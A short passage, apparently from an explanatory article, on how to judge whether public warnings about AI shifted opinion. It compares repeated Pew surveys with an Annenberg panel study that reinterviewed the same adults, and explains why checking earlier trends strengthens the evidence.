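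If Pew keeps to its schedule and finds 57% concerned in the summer of 2027, commentators will probably credit the warnings, even though nine months of other news will have passed. A wave soon after an event is better evidence of its effect than a larger one much later, and a panel study, which reinterviews the same people, is better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and reinterviewed 1,241 of them (93%) in June and July. If it interviewed them again and asked whether they had heard the warnings, it could compare how much opinions had changed since the summer among those who had and those who hadn't. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who follow AI news may have been growing more worried anyway. But the center could use the two earlier interviews to check whether the two groups' opinions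 were already diverging before September.
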